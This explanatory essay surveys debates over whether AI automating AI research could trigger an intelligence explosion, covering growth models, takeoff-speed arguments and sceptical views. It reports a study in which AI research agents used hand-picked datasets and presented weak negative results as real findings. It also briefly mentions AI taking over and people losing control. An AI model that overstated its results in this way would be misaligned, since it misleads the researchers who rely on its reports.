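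The distance to the limits involves the most guesswork. A human brain does perhaps 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28, so matching human learning would leave room for a gain of about four orders of magnitude. They allow for two to six. They then list ways learning could be more efficient than it is in the brain. For example, people spend only part of their time learning what they need for their work, so focusing on that alone might give a gain of 3 to 10 times, and better teaching material might give 3 to 300 times. Together, the listed improvements come to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, which they cut to 4 to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and some items might overlap. Adding the two ranges gives a total of 6 to 16. The effective computing behind AI is growing about tenfold a year, so each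 order of magnitude counts as a year of progress.

The simulation repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. The table below gives the share of runs that reach each result and, for comparison, the share that would do so if software progress stayed constant at its initial speed-up and never reached a limit. The comparison shares follow directly from the range of 2 to 32.

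| Progress at recent rates | Time taken | Simulation | Initial speed-up only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, then, the feedback adds almost nothing on balance. Some runs accelerate, but others slow down or come close to the limits. Over four months, however, feedback doubles the chance of three years' progress and accounts for every run with ten years' progress. If Davidson and Houlden are right, an explosion in the strict sense would probably be a short burst.

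With all inputs at their middle values, there is hardly an explosion. Software progress jumps to eight times its old pace, which amounts to four years of overall AI progress per year. Each doubling then takes about 3% less time than the last, until software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits. After that, r is below 1 and progress slows. Four years of progress in one would still be dramatic, since it took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT and another three to get to o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models.

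Davidson and Houlden think AI would not make 30 years of progress in one year without a major change in how it works. With current methods, that much progress would take about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement, nearly twice their highest estimate.

They say that much of this is judgement and that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. Besides the three main inputs, they had to assume that software had recently been doubling every three months, and that each doubling of effective computing would keep improving AI as much as before. Epoch's estimate of the doubling time for training efficiency was eight or nine months. Two variants of the model give similar results for three years of progress in one year. A variant in which AI speeds up research gradually before full automation raises the share of runs with ten years of progress in one year to 32%, but it also starts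 from more favourable values of r and the distance to the limits.

### The warning of September 2026

The argument gained more prominent supporters in September 2026, when *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* appeared with 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, noted that OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic had also put their names to it. Davidson and his earlier co-author Daniel Eth are among the 22 as well, so the paper is partly a wider endorsement of existing work.

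Chan and colleagues argue that an explosion is consistent with the evidence and that governments should prepare for it now, though they do not predict one. They want companies to report how far they have automated their research and governments to have ways to slow the process down. They name four things that could prevent an explosion: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. They think the gains from AI are still below the level needed to set off an explosion but are probably getting close.

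Their main calculation uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of earlier estimates for three fields of AI research, which makes the growth exponent p = 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, as at present, nine doublings would take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

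The result depends on some generous assumptions. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times the progress, although duplicated effort should keep the gain below twofold. The calculation also ignores shortages of computing power and data. The formula predicts infinite speed at about 19 months, so the tenfold speed arrives just before the model breaks down. With Forethought's middle growth exponent of 1.05 and the same first doubling time, a tenfold speed-up would take about ten years.

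Chan and colleagues make the very cautious assumption that replacing thousands of people with the equivalent of millions brings no immediate jump in speed, so progress starts at today's pace. Their explosion comes entirely from the feedback, while in Forethought's middle case nearly all the extra speed comes from the jump. The two calculations therefore support each other less than their similar conclusions suggest. But the case for very fast progress does not depend on a single mechanism, and someone who doubts the feedback still has to explain why the jump would be small.

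### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He had argued for more than a year that AI's poor ability to learn on the job limited its usefulness. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his forecast for two reasons, which were reports from inside the AI companies and developments in mathematics.

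Patel recalls that in 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 it won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 it took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Ord has pointed out that there is still very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

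He thinks this kind of skill matters even more in AI research. Mathematicians value a proof less if it teaches them nothing new, but AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method trains a better model, and they can use it without a theory of why it works. Much AI research also consists of patiently combining known ideas. According to Patel, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before it appeared in 2017.

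The comparison with mathematics leaves out the time and compute needed to check an idea. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but a new training method may need an experiment that uses a lot of compute to show whether it works at full scale. Trying thousands of ideas could therefore be much slower in AI research than in mathematics, unless small experiments predict the results of large ones well.

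*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) argues that good measures of AI progress already exist, in response to an objection from Cindy Wu. She wrote that turning vague goals into measures that AI cannot game is most of the work of building general AI. Patel's main example from early training is how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which this stage is meant to improve. Another measure could be how quickly AI masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods that do well on one measure also tend to be useful elsewhere. The transformer, for example, was built for translation but proved useful for other tasks.

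Patel argues that AI that is good at AI research would lead to AI that is good at everything. He considers GPT-6 still narrow, since it can solve famous mathematical problems but cannot edit his videos, yet it does almost everything far better than GPT-3. He expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as separates those two models.

Wu's objection also concerns training data, and Patel has some evidence on this point. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in early training than better designs did. The data improved mostly through better ways to filter text and to generate it artificially. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other fields, so AI that could replace them could do it too. The finding applies less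 to later training, where a company may need doctors or lawyers to judge the quality of a model's answers.

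## The case for faster progress without a sudden break

Others accept most of this argument but do not expect a sudden start. They think AI will help with AI research a little at first and then a lot, so progress will speed up over several years and could become very fast. They also think progress can keep accelerating for a long time without heading for infinity.

### Mediocre self-improvement comes first

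Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), set out this view in his blog post *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He starts from the idea that a slightly worse version of something is easier to invent than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore build slightly worse AI before anybody builds extremely intelligent AI, and the slightly worse AI will already be changing the world. Self-improvement should follow the same pattern. AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, and will already have sped up progress by then.

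Christiano expects investors to help make progress more gradual by funding intermediate systems. If a company can raise enough money to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train a weaker system that would still transform the world, and made enormous profits for those six months.

People usually call this view "slow takeoff", where takeoff means the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The name is misleading, because AI would change the world sooner if it mattered before becoming superintelligent. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and he expects it will. Annual growth would then pass through about 19% on its way from 3% to 100%. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance,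 according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a transcript of an online discussion in which Yudkowsky answers the post section by section. He replies that a mediocre self-improver might come only a month or an hour before a great one. He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average but keeps growing at 1.001, although the two reactors are almost the same.

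How sudden this is depends on how long each generation lasts. With a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles every 693 generations. If a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, the number doubles in less than a second. If a generation lasted a week, as a round of AI research might, doubling would take more than 13 years, and nobody would notice the reactor passing its critical point. The comparison therefore supports a sudden takeoff only if generations are short or the factor is well above 1.

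Yudkowsky's other main example is the human brain. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain design but less than 10% of our effect on the world. Christiano argues that this gap arose because evolution was not selecting for usefulness. AI developers are, so they should find the useful intermediate designs. Yudkowsky answers that the jump still happened, so some small changes in design produce huge changes in ability.

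He is right that such changes exist, but the human brain is a single case. The length of tasks AI can complete has so far grown from a few seconds to fifteen hours in about 14 doublings, without a comparable leap. This favours Christiano's view, though it doesn't rule out a later leap.

### The years before full automation

The process also starts gradually because AI will be able to do most research tasks before it can do all of them. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson expect human researchers to concentrate on whatever AI still cannot do, which would speed up progress well before full automation.

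Suppose, for simplicity, that research consists of many equally long tasks. AI does some of them instantly, and people divide their hours among the rest. When AI does half the tasks, people can spend twice as much time on each remaining one, so research goes twice as fast. At 80% it goes five times as fast, at 90% ten times, and at 99% a hundred times.

These figures also show a weakness in the argument. If the automated share of research rises steadily from zero to 100% over ten years, research is twice as fast after five years as it was at the start, ten times as fast after nine, and a hundred times as fast only about five weeks before the end. Partial automation spreads out the early part of the speed-up, but in this simple case most of the rise still comes very late.

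Real research would probably be less lopsided. Experiments need chips and time, which limits the speed-up however quickly AI does everything else. The last tasks to automate may be the hardest, which would stretch out the final stage. Early automation also uses up easy improvements, so Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate of the jump at full automation.

In an earlier model, summarised in Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. It would become significantly superhuman within another year. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is dangerously steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the one next to it. Davidson's work also shows that an explosion can follow a gradual start.

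### Faster than any exponential but never infinite

What happens after a gradual start depends on the shape of the curve. Ord's main example of growth that keeps accelerating without an asymptote is the formula

dA/dt = kA log A

Dividing both sides by A gives its growth rate, which is also the rate at which log A rises. That rate is proportional to log A, so log A grows exponentially and A grows as the exponential of an exponential. If A starts at 2 and its logarithm doubles every year, A reaches 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 over the first four years. After six years it is 2^64, one more than the total number of grains on the chessboard. After ten years it has 309 digits but is still finite.

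Ord tests whether a formula has an asymptote by adding up the time A takes to pass through every level. With dA/dt = A² and a start at 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's example, and the total is one unit of time. With A log A, as in the example above, A takes a year to go from 2 to 4, another to go from 4 to 16, and another to go from 16 to 256. There are infinitely many such steps, so the total time is infinite and there is no asymptote. Squaring the logarithm is enough to bring the asymptote back.

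Although many people associate Kurzweil with the idea of a technological singularity, he preferred a model of "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* describes the history of technology this way. The roboticist Hans Moravec instead used a power law with an asymptote in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003).

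Kurzweil objected that finite matter and energy could hardly produce infinite knowledge. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that the trends so far matched a double exponential and explained the extra logarithm as a network effect.

The objection from finite resources applies to both formulas, so it does not really favour A log A. Both must fail at some point, since even a number with 309 digits is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Until then, which formula fits better depends on how research works. Ord himself thinks duplicated effort or the growing difficulty of ideas could easily push growth out of this narrow zone.

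### Feedback that takes time

Ord's stronger argument is that feedback takes time. In models based on differential equations, every improvement starts to help immediately, but researchers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Progress therefore comes in steps, each taking one generation time.

Suppose each step adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If every step takes three months, these five take 15 months. The matching differential equation reaches infinity after three months. The stepped process still grows faster than any exponential, but it can complete only finitely many steps by any given date, and each step adds a finite amount, so it has no vertical asymptote. This remains true if the steps get shorter, as long as they never fall below some minimum length.

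From this, Ord derives a theorem with two conditions. A reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when:

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the gains from the steps add up to infinity.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many steps happen before any given date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a ceiling no matter how many steps there are. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many steps fit into a finite time and carry A past every level.

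Generation times can shrink towards zero without producing an asymptote, however large the gains are. This happens if they follow the earlier series of 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, because the total time grows without limit.

Ord gives two extreme examples to show how separate the conditions are. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048. After 25 months it has 620 digits, but it never has an asymptote.

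In the second example, generation times fall slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01, and the nth step adds only 1/n to A. From the same start, A grows from 1 to only about 517 in the first 100 years, then reaches infinity about seven months later. The process that never reaches infinity is a far greater concern for anyone worried about fast progress.

Measurements of AI progress can mislead in the same way. Suppose some measure of capability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. A power law fitted to the second and third of these rates would put the asymptote only about two months later. But the growth rate may simply keep rising by ten percentage points a month. As a smooth curve, the growth rate after t months is 0.1t. Adding this up over time gives log A = 0.05t² if A starts at 1, so

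A = e^(0.05t²)

A has grown only about 3.5-fold by the date when the power law predicts infinity. It has grown about 1,300-fold after one year and three-trillion-fold after two, but it remains finite at every date. Ord concludes that high returns to research over a limited range are some evidence of an explosion but cannot confirm one. He suggests that leading AI companies should have to report their generation times, particularly for training.

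### From human speed to machine speed

Generation times probably have a minimum, because the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. Ord estimates that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, and that improving the main training process takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around its model in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes if the model stayed the same.

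Ord therefore thinks an intelligence explosion could go through four phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times approach their minimum, the growth rate levels off and progress becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, AI approaches a ceiling and progress flattens out.

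For example, suppose every step doubles A. The first step takes a year, and each later step takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Growth speeds up for a little over nine years, during which A doubles 24 times. A then doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold a year, until it nears the ceiling. Without the minimum, A would reach infinity after ten years. The two curves are identical until A has grown nearly 17-million-fold, so until then nobody could tell from the curve whether it had an asymptote.

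A minimum generation time rules out the asymptote, but growth is exponential only if every step also improves A by the same proportion, which Ord considers plausible but does not prove. If the proportional gains kept getting larger, as they do when each step adds A², progress would keep accelerating even with steps of a fixed length. If they got smaller, progress would slow down. The third phase therefore still depends on whether better AI researchers can keep up with the growing difficulty of ideas.

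### Retraining each new model

Training is one example of a slow step. In early 2025, training one of the most advanced models from scratch took about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would probably delay an acceleration in AI progress but not stop it.

The argument starts from a rough estimate that, after full automation, software must double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from two doublings to more than ten. For the whole loop to go twice as fast, training must also take half as long. A company can use one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration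 takes about 20% longer.

Retraining lowers the exponent p in the growth law from 1.2 to about 1.17. Adding one doubling never brings p down to 1, however slowly progress was going to accelerate. Retraining matters more in very fast scenarios. If one doubling of software would have been enough to double the pace, retraining raises that to two, and p falls from 2 to 1.5.

Forethought also ran a simple simulation, which gives a larger delay. In the simulation, AI research suddenly becomes fully automated when a training run still takes 100 days. The company then splits its computing power equally between finding better algorithms and continually retraining its model. The table shows how long the simulation takes to reach infinity. Its first column gives the number of software doublings needed to double the pace of progress.

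| Doublings needed | Without retraining | With 100-day initial run | With 30-day initial run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long with the longer initial run and about twice as long with the shorter one. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if training still takes about three months when the explosion begins. Improvements that don't need a new training run, such as better prompts or more efficient ways to run a model, could speed up the explosion.

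The two estimates differ mainly because the 20% figure is based on a gradual build-up, during which companies have already shortened their training runs. An argument for slower progress therefore cannot rely on both partial automation spreading the speed-up over years and three-month training runs causing a long delay, because companies would have had time and good reason to shorten those runs.

Ord's theorem exposes a gap in Forethought's reasoning. Eth and Davidson suggest that if each training run is somewhat shorter than the last, the runs could eventually take almost no time. But runs can keep getting shorter without ever falling below a month, and even runs that shrink towards zero may do so too slowly to produce an asymptote. Eth and Davidson also assume that companies can shorten training by splitting it across enough chips. If companies can't, retraining could slow progress much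 more.

### Gradual progress can still overwhelm institutions

Ord warns that a constant speed-up could be dangerous on its own. If AI made research ten times as fast and nothing else changed, progress would follow the same curve as before, but each year would bring a decade's worth. A government that took two years to write a rule would have to anticipate 20 years of progress. During a three-month safety test, two and a half years' worth of improvements would arrive.

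Progress can also be too fast while it is slowing down, as in the earlier cases with r below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and software takes a month to double after full automation. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. Eth and Davidson thought this might be similar to the yearly improvement in the most advanced AI in early 2025 from software, chips and spending combined. But this improvement would start from AI that could already do all AI research.

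People outside the AI companies may also see less of the build-up than Christiano expects. Yudkowsky predicts that the world economy will grow at about 5% a year until AI suddenly takes over, because regulation and slow adoption will keep earlier systems from having much effect. He argues, for example, that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little good if most of the delay comes from approval and distribution. AI could therefore improve gradually inside a company while its effects on everyone else arrived all at once.

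Governments could try to keep the pace steady. Eth and Davidson suggest that progress might stay close to exponential if people put up barriers when it seemed too fast and removed them when it seemed too slow, much as many countries did with COVID lockdowns. This would work only if governments reacted quickly enough. If AI doubled in efficiency every month, a response that took a year would come after about a 4,000-fold improvement.

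## The case that self-improvement stays modest

Hardly any sceptic now denies that AI helps to improve AI. They doubt that this help adds up to an explosion, for reasons that people on both sides often run together:

- **The loop does not close.** AI does more and more of the research, but people still do some essential part of it, and progress depends on their pace.
- **The loop closes but fades.** AI can do all the research, but improvements become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them.
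- **The loop runs but the world changes slowly.** AI may improve very quickly, while hospitals, courts and companies take years to make use of it.

Each claim needs its own evidence. If an AI fails at a research project, that suggests AI research still needs humans, but it is weak evidence of diminishing returns. Someone who expects the world to change slowly can accept an intelligence explosion inside an AI company without contradiction.

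The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes handing a task to AI from automating it, and automating every task from automating the whole process. Even an automated process may not bring faster progress, and faster progress need not lead to recursive self-improvement or an explosion. People often use evidence for one of these steps as evidence for the final one.

### Whether AI can do without people

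Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would keep the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to write down. He cites programming as a precedent, since many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

He also helped run a direct test of the claim. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and chips for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers.

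The agents did all the engineering without help, and their ideas were close to the human researchers'. But they tested the ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their credit unspent. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and didn't see that the criticism called for a different experiment.

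This evidence is limited. It covers two papers, the graders knew AI had written them, and the main model, Claude Opus 4.8, is no longer the newest. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but OpenAI has since released GPT-6. Narayanan himself leaves these results out of his argument because AI might soon overcome the weaknesses.

Conferences have accepted AI-written papers too, including one at the main ACL conference on language research in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, since developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Acceptance also depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again.

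In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to, pointing out that something outside the model has to determine which changes are improvements. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from training that rewards a model for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. Someone has to choose those problems and build the checks, and success at them doesn't show that the model can do the other work needed to improve itself.

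He compares a closed loop to a microphone placed next to its own loudspeaker. Copies of one model share the same training, so without fresh input they may converge on the same ideas. The comparison illustrates this loss of variety well, but it works less well as an argument against rapid growth, because the loudspeaker's howl grows rapidly, getting louder on each pass through the loop until the amplifier reaches its limit.

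Patel responds to the worry about checkable tasks by citing the transformer and reasoning models. AI companies first built reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple coding problems, and they now help in many other fields. People still choose the next test, but this means they may not need a separate test for every ability.

None of the equations requires an AI that improves itself. METR (2026) avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people define it so differently, and instead asks how strongly better AI speeds up the development of better AI. An accelerating loop can include people, chips and data, as long as they don't hold it back.

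If people hold research back, they limit its speed but don't necessarily make it slow. In a simple model where all tasks are equally long, if people keep 5% of the work, research can go at most 20 times as fast as before. With a fixed number of people, progress would then slow again as ideas get harder to find, so the speed-up would be large but the acceleration would not sustain itself.

Of the three claims, this one has weakened the most in 2026. According to Anthropic, by May Claude was writing 80% of the code that the company added to its products and systems. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat human experts at clearly measured research tasks, such as training small language models more efficiently. Only a narrower claim remains, that AI cannot yet choose good questions or recognise when to start again. Narayanan hopes that people will deliberately stay involved,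 because they could lose control if the loop closed fully. He thinks regulators should focus more on this than on the amount of computing a company uses.

### Ted Chiang's compilers

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compares self-improving AI to a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Compilers can improve themselves, but only up to a point.

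Suppose a programmer writes a new compiler that produces very fast programs, and compiles its code with an old, poor compiler. The new compiler makes other programs fast but is itself slow, because the old one built it. If the new compiler then compiles its own code, the resulting compiler also runs fast. Repeating this step produces the same program, because nobody has put a new idea into the code.

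Chiang's essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* appeared in the *New Yorker* in March 2021. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes it as a careful examination of the fear that programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves. According to *Until Its Time Comes*, Chiang thinks recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole, not in individuals.

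The comparison is imperfect because an AI researcher would do the programmer's job as well as the compiler's. It could write new code, test it and learn from the result. The Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the systems Kirgis and colleagues list, has coding agents rewrite their own code and keeps those that score well on programming tests. But parts of its search process stay fixed. Chiang's comparison still works as a warning that a system may soon exhaust the gains from the parts it can change.

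### François Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, gave a broader argument in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes much of the essay. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

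Chollet thinks intelligence can't keep growing through improvements to the brain alone, because a brain also needs a body, an upbringing and problems to solve. Children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human intelligence, and people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over the world. Most of our ability to solve problems lies in books, tools and institutions. He therefore expects that a superhuman AI in today's world would achieve little more than a clever person does.

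He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replies with an old rule for predicting coin tosses. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, for example, the rule gives a probability of about 67% for heads on the next toss. It learns the bias of any coin from experience and fails to help only when past tosses carry no information about future ones. The real world is full of patterns, so a method can be general in practice without working in every imaginable universe, which seems to settle the point about the theorem.

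The argument from clever people is harder to judge. Yudkowsky objects that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences between people are little evidence of what a very different mind could do. Chimpanzees' failure to build rockets, for example, did not show that humans couldn't reach the Moon. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 taught itself the board game Go in three days without studying human games and far surpassed the best human players.

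Go has fixed rules, though, and a computer can play it millions of times. The same is partly true of mathematics, where AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem. Chollet had said that exceptional intelligence does not solve major outstanding problems on its own, which now looks wrong for problems whose answers a computer can check. His argument holds up better where progress has to wait for real-world results, as in medicine and, to some extent, AI research that requires large experiments.

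In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, Chollet calls self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but says that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times as fast and guesses that progress might become only 50 times as fast. If extra speed has the same effect as extra researchers, his guess implies a λ of about 0.57 in the Jones equation, close to the 0.6 in the earlier examples. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

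### Does science advance in a straight line?

Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, argues that scientific advances get harder very quickly, so science progresses roughly linearly although the effort behind it grows exponentially. The number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, but physics made no more progress from 1940 to 1990 than in the 50 years before. Computers became a million times faster after 1960, while he judges that the stock of good algorithms grew only a few times larger.

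Yudkowsky accepts that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear and blames human bureaucracy. But he disputes Chollet's claim that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor, citing the world economy, which has long done so. This example refutes the general claim but doesn't show that AI research could grow that way on fixed chips. The economy's inputs grew too, and in the Jones model long-run growth needs more and more researchers. It also isn't obvious how to measure a decade of progress in physics. As with chess ratings, progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another.

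Chollet's essay contains a simulation meant to show why science slows down. A new field has 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 units of effort each and pick the discoveries that give them the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieves a total impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

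He calls this an exponential decline, but the numbers don't fit one. An exponential decline from 801 to 310 would leave the third researcher with about 120 points, half the actual figure. Two researchers together achieve 1.39 times as much as one, and three achieve 1.69 times as much, which is close to √2 and √3. Total impact in the simulation grows roughly with the square root of total effort until the researchers have collected about two-thirds of the available impact.

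If the effort needed for each step forward rose exponentially, exponentially growing effort would produce only linear progress, as Chollet says. Under a square-root law, however, progress doubles every time total effort quadruples, so when effort grows exponentially, progress also grows exponentially, at half the rate.

The same applies to Chollet's self-improving AI. He assumes that its speed rises in proportion to everything it has discovered so far, and concludes that its progress will soon drop towards zero. Under the square-root law from his own simulation, the gain in speed exactly cancels the growing difficulty, and progress is steady until good discoveries run short. In the growth law, this means r is 0.5 and p is 0. Steady progress is still not an explosion, so a milder form of the sceptical conclusion still holds, but it depends on the random numbers Chollet chose "because I have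 no data".

Arguments for rapid self-improvement have had the same problem. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that leading philosophers and AI researchers have defended it with growth assumptions they do not adequately support. This criticism is fair when applied to Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. It applies less to recent work that tries to estimate the returns to research from data, although those estimates are still rough.

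### Ramez Naam's missing explosion

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects progress to be extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates from current data that this feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

Naam argues that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, but that real AI research is much messier than a benchmark. Keeping up the pace of progress also takes exponentially more resources, and ideas get harder to find, so companies may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing down. On this view, the use of AI in research can grow without progress speeding up, and in September 2026 Naam saw no sign that it was speeding up.

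If AI progress works like the reactor in Yudkowsky's comparison, a shortfall of 5 to 10 times could mean that each improvement in AI leads, through AI's own research, to another only 0.1 to 0.2 times as large, which leads to a still smaller one, and so on. The total gain would then be 1/(1 − 0.1) to 1/(1 − 0.2) times the original, or about 1.11 to 1.25 times. Feedback would add 11% to 25% to what people and extra chips achieve, and would die out without them.

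But the strength of the feedback can change. In the simple model of equally long tasks, automating another 1% of the tasks speeds up research by about 2% when AI already does half of them, 11% when it does 90%, and 25% when it does 95%. A loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak today could therefore become strong enough even if ideas remain just as hard to find. The model ignores the shortage of chips, so these speedups are probably too high. Even so, measurements taken when research is half automated are a poor guide to how strong the feedback would be under full automation.

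The best evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is a comparison of forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google for the length of tasks that AI completes successfully 80% of the time. Task lengths extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure. Those in *AI 2027* were 111 times the figure for OpenAI and 114 times the figure for Google.

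These are large errors, but exponential growth can make up for them quickly. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the recent pace of one doubling every four months, real work would lag behind the tests by about 20 months. Naam's stronger point is that the gap is widening, because the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the lag will keep growing.

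In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that companies can make up for weak agents by running huge numbers of them. If he is right, going from thousands of researchers to millions would not bring dramatic gains. An example in Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet supports Naam. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online in a single game. Yudkowsky attributes their loss to the slowness of human speech, which AI agents might avoid by sharing information more directly. But copies of the same model may make the same mistakes, however quickly they communicate.

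Later evidence has weakened one step of Naam's argument. The economist Noah Smith, who published the September essay on his blog, lists the strongest evidence on each side in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). His evidence against Naam includes a November report in which METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that AI progress has sped up, but that each further gain costs more.

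It is now hard to argue that nothing has accelerated, but much easier to argue that the loop will fade. A system can speed up for years while people automate more of it, then slow down once nothing is left to automate.

### Fast AI in a slow world

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation will depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. Two of them made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. "Normal" there doesn't mean unimportant, since electricity and the internet also count as normal technologies.

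Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm. They criticise people who treat this delay as unavoidable, and would rather ask which parts of drug testing could safely become faster, for instance by simulating some of it on a computer. They also mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

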